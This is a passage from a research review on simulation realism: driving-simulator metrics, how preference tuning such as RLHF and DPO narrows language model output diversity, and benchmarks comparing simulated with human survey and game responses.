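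In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) also improved both measures when they adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore through self-play. The share of drives that reached their destination rose from 42 to over 90 percent, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Later in training, improving one measure worsened the other, so they kept several versions of the policy that balanced the two differently.

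Safety and realism can also diverge because infrequent collisions lower the realism score only slightly. Cornelisse reports that collisions now make up 25 percent of the score. If a simulated driver collides in 6 percent of rollouts and the real one doesn't, the collision likelihood is 0.94 and the total falls by about 0.015, which is about half of SMART's 0.030 lead over regularized self-play. Real drivers collide in far fewer than 6 percent of 8-second periods, so SMART's collisions are unrealistic as well as unsafe, but better scores for ordinary driving can easily outweigh them.

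The metric can also penalize safe driving. Cornelisse took exact copies of recorded trajectories from 5,000 scenes and marked them as having no collisions or road departures. The relabeled copies scored 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. In the recordings, 4.2 percent of trajectories contained a collision and 16.3 percent contained a road departure. Cornelisse argues that the collisions are almost certainly labeling errors, because the dataset represents normal driving. If so, the metric rewards simulators for reproducing errors in the data.

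Repeated collisions within a rollout hardly affect the score. When Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect rollouts, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single rollout barely changed it.

Cornelisse recommends treating collisions and road departures as constraints separate from the measure of human likeness. This makes sense for a policy that will drive a real car. Simulated traffic should instead collide and leave the road about as often as human drivers do, and reporting these rates separately shows whether it does.

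### Counting every moving road user

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the official score isn't enough because it covers only selected road users, mainly those with long recorded futures, and rewards similarity to recordings that may omit the cause of a driver's behavior. For example, a driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors can't see. A model trained on the recording can then learn to brake for no visible reason.

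The CRAFT method adds a second model to the simulator that rates each possible action from 0 to 1 for how reasonable it is. CRAFT then multiplies the simulator's probability for the action by e raised to twice the rating, so the best-rated actions can gain a factor of about 7 over the worst. In one scene, the original simulator copied a recorded car's braking, which left the simulated car stopped in the middle of an empty road. With CRAFT, the car kept going. The official score was 0.612 for the stopped car and 0.510 for the moving one.

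The researchers therefore added two kinds of measure that cover all moving road users. The first is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the simulated and recorded histograms with their average and so stays finite even if one has empty bins. The second is the rate of abnormal events. The table shows the results for a simulator called CAT-K.

| Measure | Recorded traffic | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
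|---|---|---|---|
| Official realism score | – | 0.765 | 0.719 |
| Distance for speed (× 100) | 0 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Distance for turning speed (× 100) | 0 | 2.96 | 2.20 |
| Distance for gap to nearest road user (× 100) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Moving road users that collide | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a traffic-light violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |

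CRAFT brought all three event rates closer to the recorded rates. This is good evidence that rare behavior became more realistic, although the second model learned from automatic labels for the same kinds of event. The violations include staying stopped at a green light, which partly explains why they appear in a fifth of the recorded scenes.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues attribute the lower official score to departures from incomplete recordings. But CRAFT may also have made the rollouts too similar. The average position error fell from 3.88 to 3.55 meters, while the error of the closest of the 32 rollouts rose from 1.99 to 3.34 meters. The closest rollout was hardly better than a typical one, as would happen if all 32 were nearly the same.

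The added measures can't detect this loss of variety, because they pool road users from different scenes. A simulator that produces the same future every time it runs a scene could still have the right overall distribution of speeds and the right number of collisions. A rank histogram of how far each car travels would be a more direct test. If the simulator is faithful, the real distance should fall outside the range of 32 rollouts about 6 percent of the time (2 in 33).

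## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Language models usually give less varied answers after tuning than before it. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known kind of preference tuning, made a model's outputs more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Researchers have since proposed several causes, including the formula that tuning maximizes, the judges' tastes, and the example answers that a model learns from before preference tuning.

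### The objective and its optimum

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe RLHF in three steps.

1. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one in each pair.
2. A reward model learns to give every response a score, r. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the share of judges who prefer A to B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers A.
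3. Developers train the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty:

average reward − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the model in training, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, averaged over the trained model's own responses. It discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point, and a smaller β weakens it. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the model to the judges' choices without a separate reward model but has the same optimum:

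π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities total 1. Rearranging this formula gives r(y) = β ln(Z × π*(y)/π_ref(y)). Substituting that into the objective gives β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Z cancels when comparing two responses:

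log odds of A after tuning = log odds before tuning + (r_A − r_B)/β

Most of the proposed causes change one of the terms in this equation.

### How a 60 percent majority becomes 98 percent

Suppose 60 percent of judges prefer A to B, and the starting model gives each half the time. The reward gap is ln(60/40) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1 the odds after tuning are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60 percent of the time, matching the share of judges who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the gap counts ten times as much, so the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98 percent of the time.

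Slocum and colleagues state the same result for two outcomes as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × p^(1/β), where p is the share of judges who prefer y. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, the minority answer appears about once in a million responses.

The match at β = 1 depends on the starting model choosing evenly between the answers. If it already gave A 60 percent of the time, tuning at β = 1 would raise that to 69 percent, because the majority would count twice, in the starting model and in the reward. In the five-answer example, suppose the starting model matches people perfectly, at 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent, and judges favor answers in proportion to their popularity. At β = 1, the tuned model gives the middle answer 62 percent of the time, and its variance falls from 1.2 to 0.62. At β =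 0.1, it gives the middle answer 99.9 percent of the time and is almost identical to the modal model.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, since every response that the starting model could give keeps some probability. That is true, but the probability could be as low as one in a million, which is of little use to anyone simulating a population.

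Amplifying the majority can be useful when judges disagree because some of them made mistakes. A sharper model then works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues note that judges disagree 37 percent of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this is probably noise. But the formula amplifies the majority in the same way whether the minority made a mistake or sincerely held a different opinion.

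The KL penalty also does two jobs at once. It equals the average of −ln π_ref(y) minus the entropy of the trained model, so it discourages responses that the starting model finds unlikely and encourages variety. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the judges also weakens the encouragement of variety. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy its own weight, α, which changes the optimum to

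π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

If the model starts out giving A 60 percent of the time and 60 percent of judges prefer A, then after tuning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 it gives A 61 percent of the time. With the ordinary objective, it gives A 99 percent of the time.

Raising the temperature of the ordinary tuned model to 1/β, here 10, would have the same effect for one-token answers, but longer texts become incoherent at much lower temperatures. When Slocum and colleagues asked for stories about a doctor, their DPO model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4 it varied the names but also produced strings of non-words. Their own method added variety with much less damage, although quality still declined as α approached 1. The best results came from values of α between β and 1.

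### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

A common explanation for this narrowing is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose people's answers form two separate peaks, and a modeler has to approximate them with a single bell curve. Minimizing the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the model's answers, puts the curve on one peak (mode-seeking) because it heavily penalizes answers in the empty middle. Minimizing the forward KL divergence, which is averaged over people's answers, gives a wide curve that covers both peaks (mass-covering).

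GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple for the data. A language model can represent two peaks, and both divergences are then zero only when the model equals its target. They argue that the problem is the target itself, so a model can collapse by solving its training problem correctly. For example, if two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, the optimum makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

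If the penalty uses the forward direction, the optimum becomes β × π_ref(y) ÷ (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant, larger than every reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table applies both formulas to the judges who split 60–40, starting from a reference model that gives both answers equal probability.

| β | Share of A with the usual penalty | Share of A with the forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
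| 1 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | Almost exactly 100% | 98.8% |

Both optima concentrate as β shrinks, as GX-Chen and colleagues say. But the minority answer's share falls much more slowly under the forward penalty, roughly in proportion to β, and at β = 0.01 the answer still appears in about 1 percent of responses. The choice of divergence therefore matters for rare answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Choice of Divergence*, calling this choice a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse. Mode-seeking may also add to the narrowing in practice, since real training stops before it reaches the optimum.

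Neither penalty helps when two responses earn the same reward, because their odds stay the same as in the starting model. If judges are evenly split between responses A and B but the starting model gives A 90 percent of the time, the tuned model does too, whatever the value of β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes how the penalty carries over the starting model's bias in this way, and calls the extreme case, in which a minority preference disappears, "preference collapse."

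When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which response is more common. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated two good responses with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The lower-reward response was initially more likely, by 1.9 on the log-odds scale. The two should be equally common at β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.13, and in the simulation the more common response switched between β = 0.15 and 0.10. The ratio between them stays within four to one only if β is between about 0.08 and 0.49, so a developer could easily miss the range that keeps both common.

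Their remedy raises the reward of good responses that the starting model rarely gives, so that all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. That restores diversity, but it wouldn't reproduce human behavior. If every answer to the five-answer question counted as good, the remedy would produce the uniform model. For the optimum to equal the human distribution g, the reward would have to be β ln(g(y)/π_ref(y)), up to a constant.

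### Judges' taste for typical text

So far the rewards have reflected what judges think of each answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges also favor familiar text for its own sake. They model the reward as

r(y) = true quality + a × ln π_ref(y)

where the second term measures how typical the response is and a is the strength of the bias. (They call it α.) Putting this into the equation for the optimum gives

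log odds after tuning = (1 + a/β) × log odds before tuning + (gap in true quality)/β

Typicality bias therefore sharpens the starting model's distribution, even among responses of equal quality. The five-answer calculation above is the special case with equal quality and a = 1.

To estimate a, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. The response to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of a were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. At a = 0.57 and β = 0.1, preference tuning would turn a 60–40 split between two equally good one-token answers into 94–6.

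The figure doesn't apply directly to longer responses, because the estimate uses the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response. Two equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a reasonable preference for clearer writing. The evidence for a bias toward typical text is strong, but the size of that bias in real tuning is uncertain.

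*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes that a reward model that predicts the judges perfectly also learns their preference for the familiar. More data therefore wouldn't remove the bias. The same paper finds that some models are instead too diverse for their target, and that further fine-tuning can correct either error.

### Maximizing reward without a penalty

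Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in reward maximization itself. A model learns from the answers it samples, so common answers get more of the updates. In their idealized version of training, the log odds of A against B change at the rate

p_A × (r_A − average reward) − p_B × (r_B − average reward)

where p_A and p_B are the current probabilities. Suppose A and B are both right and earn 1, while wrong answers earn 0. The model starts with 30 percent on A, 20 percent on B and 50 percent on wrong answers. A and B both beat the average reward by 0.5, but A's update is 0.15 and B's only 0.10. If training follows this equation until wrong answers fall to 1 percent, A's share of the right answers rises from 60 to about 83 percent.

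This is compatible with the finding that equal rewards leave the odds unchanged, because that finding depends on a KL penalty. The penalty makes the starting model's way of dividing probability between tied answers the single best one. Without it, every division earns the same reward, so the course of training determines which one the model ends up with. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their proof covers only reward maximization without a penalty. They say that a KL penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning.

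They also tested the explanation directly on a simulated grid with four equally rewarded regions. A standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for exploration. When they divided each reward by how often that outcome had appeared in the latest batch, the same method found all four.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their diversity

Formulas can show that preference tuning is able to narrow a model, but not how much of the narrowing in a real model it caused. Karouzos and colleagues measured this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. They tested 13 models of 7 billion parameters, all descended from one base model along three lineages:

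- Think models reason before they answer. They first went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same kinds of stage, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

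The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, on 15 tasks that included summaries, stories, mathematics, programming and questions about values. They removed any reasoning and measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 final answers. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
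|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think lineage, supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the loss, leaving little for preference tuning to remove. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because that lineage didn't start from the base model. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, whose diversity had already fallen to 38 percent, and raised diversity to 62 percent. DPO then removed more than a third of the remaining diversity.

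Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model even when its objective has no flaw. As in base-model training, the model learns to reproduce the frequencies in its examples. If those examples come from two models that write similarly, a model that reproduces them accurately will also have a narrow range of outputs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a clear example, in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

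The same paper also cites a study by Liu with the opposite result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions got only one kind of answer. The two results are compatible if the loss of diversity depends mainly on which training stage first uses narrow data or applies strong pressure. Karouzos and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Olmo 3, but they compared existing models rather than varying the data in a controlled experiment.

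Their results count against the strongest version of the argument about reward maximization. The reinforcement learning stage in the Think and Instruct lineages had no KL penalty, yet it slightly increased diversity in one and reduced it by only 5 points in the other. Such training may eventually lead to collapse, but these runs stopped long before that. Grade-school mathematics was an exception. The Instruct model lost 37 percent of the base model's diversity there during reinforcement learning alone, as its answers converged on one way of solving each problem.

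RL-Zero kept its diversity partly because it changed less than Think and Instruct did. An AI judge found its stories about as good as the base model's, but preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time.

### Different words, similar content

The tuned models' stories were more alike than the base model's, even though their vocabulary was no narrower. On story prompts, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 from either tuned model were as varied as 2.6.

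Of the 15 tasks, PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, is the closest to an opinion survey. Semantic diversity on PRISM fell by 78 percent in both lineages, and most of the loss had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear whether the models also expressed a narrower range of opinions. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of responses contradicted each other, on a scale where 1 is neutral and higher values mean net contradiction. The score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 for Think and to 0.95 for Instruct. Think's responses had become much more alike in the embedding but still contradicted each other on balance, and the researchers couldn't tell whether that reflected a real range of positions or inconsistency.

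They also made the Think models skip their reasoning, to see whether the format caused the narrowing, and concluded that this didn't restore diversity. That is true for most tasks, including PRISM, where diversity rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. But in their results for summaries of Reddit posts, diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Summary quality fell sharply without reasoning, so part of the added variety probably came from bad summaries.

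### Removing errors or removing alternatives

Some of the base model's variety comes from mistakes. On grade-school mathematics it was right in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 93 percent for Think, and a model that makes fewer errors gives more uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring diversity twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once among all 16 responses and once among the correct ones. Fewer errors cannot explain any loss of diversity that remains among the correct responses.

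| Task | Share of the loss that was real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following exact instructions | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The last figure depends on the measure. When the researchers compared the structure of working programs instead of their embeddings, the Think model's HumanEval solutions still looked alike.

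The narrowing also made extra samples less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy in grade-school mathematics from 56 to 80 percent, because its errors were scattered and its correct answers matched. The same method raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because its 16 answers were nearly identical.

Making fewer errors improves an assistant but can make a simulated population less realistic, as with the quiz contestants mentioned earlier. The tasks with checkable answers don't show how much of the loss on PRISM was harmless, because contested questions have no list of correct responses.

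### Variation within and between simulated individuals

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares tuned models directly with people. It uses an earlier experiment in which people twice chose the color they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The choices show how much each person varies and how much people differ from one another. If everyone shared the same associations, these two kinds of variation would be equal on average, but people agreed with themselves more than with one another.

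The researchers simulated 150 individuals with each of ten open models, arranged in five pairs. One model in each pair had gone through an additional round of preference tuning, mostly based on judgments by other AI models. For every word and individual, the researchers took the absolute difference between the two kinds of variation and divided it by √2. The average score for humans was 15.82, and every model scored far lower. Preference tuning lowered the score by 0.495 on average, a statistically clear effect but only about 3 percent of the human value. Most of the shortfall therefore existed before the additional tuning. The experiment can't show how much of the shortfall was present in the base models, because nearly all the comparison models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and one of them through reinforcement learning.

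The score can't distinguish a population of identical, indecisive people from a divided population of consistent ones, because it takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose everyone picks at random between two colors 40 units apart. One person's choices are either 0 or 40 apart and the average distance between people is 20, so the difference is always 20 and the score is 14.1. If half the people always pick one color and half always pick the other, the score is again 14.1. This weakness may help explain why prefixing unrelated or scrambled text to the question added more diversity than personas did.

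In the second experiment, people and AI models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. For people, the average was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most AI models scored far lower, and preference tuning reduced the probability by a further 0.079. The AI models also generally showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

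The Gemma pair was an exception in both experiments, because its preference-tuned version was sometimes more diverse than its counterpart. All ten models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers excluded two from the color results because they gave too many invalid answers. The finding that preference tuning reduces diversity is fairly well supported, but the size of the effect may be quite different in the much larger models of 2026.

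### Narrow defaults and lost steerability

A model with a narrow default could still simulate a varied population if it took on other perspectives when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether tuning also damages this ability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which each option expresses one end of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model toward each end, for 12 runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

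After fine-tuning on a small fraction of the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The researchers call this "default collapse". It spread to topics absent from the training data and to answers in the models' own words, and it happened even when the model had initially favored the other side. DPO and RLHF also shifted the default toward the trained side.

The models became less steerable too. The researchers counted a question as steerable only if the model chose the matching option whichever of the two principles it was told to follow. The models could do this for most questions at first, but as training went on they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. A weaker KL penalty made this worse. The models stayed steerable longer in free-form answers, so some versions could still argue for a view after they had stopped selecting its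 option.

A model might fail in this way because it won't follow the instruction or because it can't tell which option fits. Dierking and colleagues checked by asking the models only to identify the option that expressed a given principle. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. They then fine-tuned the final Llama models on recognition questions alone, and success at both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90 percent. The similar wording of the two kinds of prompt may account for some of the improvement.

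The training was deliberately one-sided, so these results show what strong pressure can do, not how steerable any commercial model is. They still matter for simulations that rely on personas, because if tuning has weakened a model's ability to represent a minority view, adding more personas who hold that view won't bring it back into the answers. After recognition training, the repaired models could answer for either side when instructed to, but their default answers changed little and still came mostly from one side.

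## What comparisons with human populations have found

Language models often reproduce a population's average answer, or the direction in which an experiment changes behavior, without reproducing how much people differ. The evidence comes from two large benchmarks, SimBench and BehaviorBench, and from studies that repeat surveys and experiments with simulated participants.

### SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test and reports results for 45 language models. The datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles, jokes to rate and quiz questions, and their participants come from more than 130 countries. One part of the test has 7,167 cases, each pairing a question with a dataset's whole population. The other part has 6,343 cases about particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

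The score compares the model's total variation distance from people with that of the uniform model, which gives every option the same probability:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ uniform model's distance)

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that matches people only as well as the uniform one scores 0. In the five-answer example, the uniform model is 0.20 from the human answers and the narrow model is 0.40 away. The narrow model therefore scores −100, although its most common answer is right. The modal model scores −200.

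This formula fails when people split evenly, because it divides by the uniform model's distance, which is then zero. For the published scores, Hu and colleagues instead divide by the uniform model's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average were 0.35, roughly its value across the benchmark, the narrow model would score −14 on the five-answer question and the uniform model 43. The uniform model still averages zero over each dataset, but scores on single questions mean little.

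Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance from people was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for the uniform model. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

Hu and colleagues conclude that Claude's predictions are closer to a uniform distribution than to the human one. This doesn't follow from the score, which doesn't measure the distance between the model and the uniform distribution. For example, a model that gives the five answers 4, 20, 52, 20 and 4 percent of the time scores 40 by the first formula, although it is closer to the human distribution (a distance of 0.12) than to the uniform one (0.32).

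The uniform model is also easy to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* uses a harder baseline, which estimates each demographic group's answers from a separate part of the human data.

Larger models generally scored higher, but extra reasoning made little difference, lowering Claude's score by 1.3 points and raising o4-mini's by 1.2. Results varied much more between datasets. Claude scored 67 on US opinion questions but −19 on rating jokes and −9 on a test of Machiavellian traits. It scored 71 on three classic trolley dilemmas, in which one person's death can save several others, and −38 on a larger set of moral dilemmas. The trolley dilemmas are famous, so the models may have learned how people usually answer them.

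Some of the human distributions are noisy. The gambling dataset averages 17 responses per question. If people's true split between two gambles were 70–30, even a perfect model would score about 57 against 17 independent responses. Noise can't explain all of the models' poor results, though, since Claude scored 5.5 on this dataset and two of the other four leading models scored below zero.

The leading models did slightly worse when they had to simulate a particular group, losing between 1.3 and 4.6 points on the same questions. The loss was largest when groups were defined by religiosity (9.9 points) and smallest when they were defined by gender (1.2). The researchers chose questions on which groups differed most, so typical losses may be smaller.

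### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. They sorted the questions by the entropy of the human answers, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all answers are equally common. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning lowered scores. The five-answer example is in that range, with an entropy of 0.91.

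The correlation between human entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94 when results were averaged over groups of questions. Results on single questions were far less regular. A regression on the dataset, the model and human entropy explained only 17 percent of the variation in distance.

The researchers also split the average effect of tuning, a gain of 4.72 points, into two parts. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by about 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so this indirect effect was a loss of 1.74 points. The direct effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following.

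However, the researchers read answer probabilities from the base models and asked the tuned models to state percentages. The direct effect of 6.46 points therefore includes both the effect of tuning and the effect of asking for percentages, which the comparison can't separate.

The results depend heavily on how a model's answers are measured. When the researchers read answer probabilities from tuned models too, every model they tried did worse than with stated percentages, and many scored far below zero. Measured the same way as base models, tuned models would probably have shown an overall loss. The 1.74-point loss from lower entropy is probably also an underestimate, since tuned models usually spread their stated percentages more evenly than their actual answers. Tuned models would probably still do better on consensus questions and worse on divisive ones, because concentrated answer probabilities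 fit consensus better than disagreement.

The base models could have done better on divisive questions without knowing how people disagree, because near-even percentages can fit a divided population by accident, as with the Mongolian survey answers described earlier. On a question with two options, the uniform model is off by 0.45 when people split 95–5 and exactly right when they split 50–50. Several base models, including Llama 3.1 70B at 1.2, scored only a little above the uniform model overall.

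Comparing successive tuned versions of one model avoids the problem because all of them stated percentages. The OLMo 2 family includes versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO.

| Model size | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| 13 billion | −20.5 | 9.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.3 | 19.8 |

Preference tuning improved the stated percentages of the two larger models and worsened those of the smallest. It can therefore narrow a model's own answers while making the model better at describing a population. Suchecki and Florès consider low output diversity a plausible reason for the missing variance in their simulated respondents, but say that earlier research doesn't establish that preference tuning caused it.

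### BehaviorBench

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several released in 2026. The human data come from economic games on the teaching platform MobLab and from a 50-question personality survey. In most tasks, the model receives facts about one person, such as their age or earlier moves, and predicts what that person did. The researchers score each prediction, then pool the predictions and measure their Wasserstein distance from the pooled human answers. Nine of the 12 tasks have this population score.

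Claude Opus 5 ranked first for individuals and third for populations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second for individuals and first for populations. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on records of psychology experiments, ranked 18th for individuals but second for populations. These rankings depend on how many other models each model beat, not by how much. The individual ranking also includes three tasks that don't involve imitating anyone, such as an economics exam, on which Centaur did badly.

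The table gives results for four models. The first two columns cover predicting a survey answer from a person's demographics. The next two cover the opening move in a game, with distances on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, averaged over the nine population tasks.

| Model | Correct survey answers | Survey distance | Game distance, sampled moves | Game distance, stated percentages | Standard deviation ratio |
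|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.5% | 0.75 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 32.4% | 0.88 | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.63 |
| Centaur | 24.7% | 0.43 | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.93 |

GPT 5.6 Sol predicted the most survey answers correctly, but its distribution of answers was twice as far from the population's as Centaur's was. Centaur's low accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that reproduces the population's distribution guesses individuals' answers less accurately than one that always gives the most common answer. The same reasoning applies to the standard deviations, because anyone trying to guess individuals' answers correctly should give less varied answers than people do.

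That explanation doesn't apply to the opening moves, because the models had no information about the players and only had to reproduce the variety in their choices. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide money with another. All nine commercial models had the same distance from people's choices, 25.8, which suggests that they all gave the same division every time. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate, all three Claude models had a distance of 57, most likely because they always made the choice that 43 percent of people made.

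The general-purpose models described the population in percentages much better than they simulated it through sampled actions. Claude Opus 5's distance from the human distribution of opening moves fell by two thirds when it stated percentages. Centaur did worse when it stated percentages, and came last of the 17 models tested this way. SimBench scores tuned models on stated percentages, so its scores are a poor guide to how those models will behave in a simulation that samples their actions.

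Huang and colleagues estimated how much of the distance was due to chance by resampling the human answers 1,000 times and measuring how far each resample was from the original. The average of those distances is their lower bound, an estimate of the noise floor. The best model's distance was 4.6 times the lower bound on average. The ratio was only 1.3 for predicting one survey answer from a person's other 49, but 9.4 for predicting an opening move from the same player's moves in other games. Even a faithful simulator could average up to 1.4 times the lower bound, because its own answers are also a finite sample.

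The survey results are less informative than the game results. Each survey task has 1,000 human answers across 50 questions, or about 20 per question. With 20 people and 20 independent model answers in the five-answer example, a faithful model has an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.38. A model that gives the five answers 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 percent of the time averages 0.39, although its variance is a third too low. Small differences between the models' survey distances are therefore weak evidence about spread.

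Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B, on 649,000 examples from similar tasks. Population scores improved by 46 to 63 percent and individual scores by 4 to 12 percent. The people in the test were not in the training data, but most of the games and all of the survey questions were. The result shows that models can learn the distribution of answers to familiar questions, which is easier than predicting answers to new ones.

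### Right effects, wrong distributions

Bisbee and colleagues published an early warning about simulated respondents in 2024. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) summarizes their findings. The simulated answers had fairly accurate averages but too little variance, and regressions on them gave substantially different coefficients from regressions on real answers. A researcher could therefore estimate average opinion reasonably well from the simulation and still draw the wrong conclusion about who holds which opinion. The same prompt also produced different results when Bisbee and colleagues reused it later.

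Simulated participants do better at showing whether an experiment has an effect than at reproducing the distribution of human responses. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested language models in nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what minimum price to set in an auction. The human data came from a large project that had recently repeated the same experiments. The models included GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They received the original instructions where possible and played the same number of rounds.

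The models reproduced most of the effects, even though they were prompted to maximize profit and the prompts didn't mention human biases. Like people, for example, they set higher minimum prices when there were more bidders. But their decisions were far from people's by Wasserstein distance, and they missed much of the spread, the extreme choices and the separate peaks in the human data. Changing the sampling settings or asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap.

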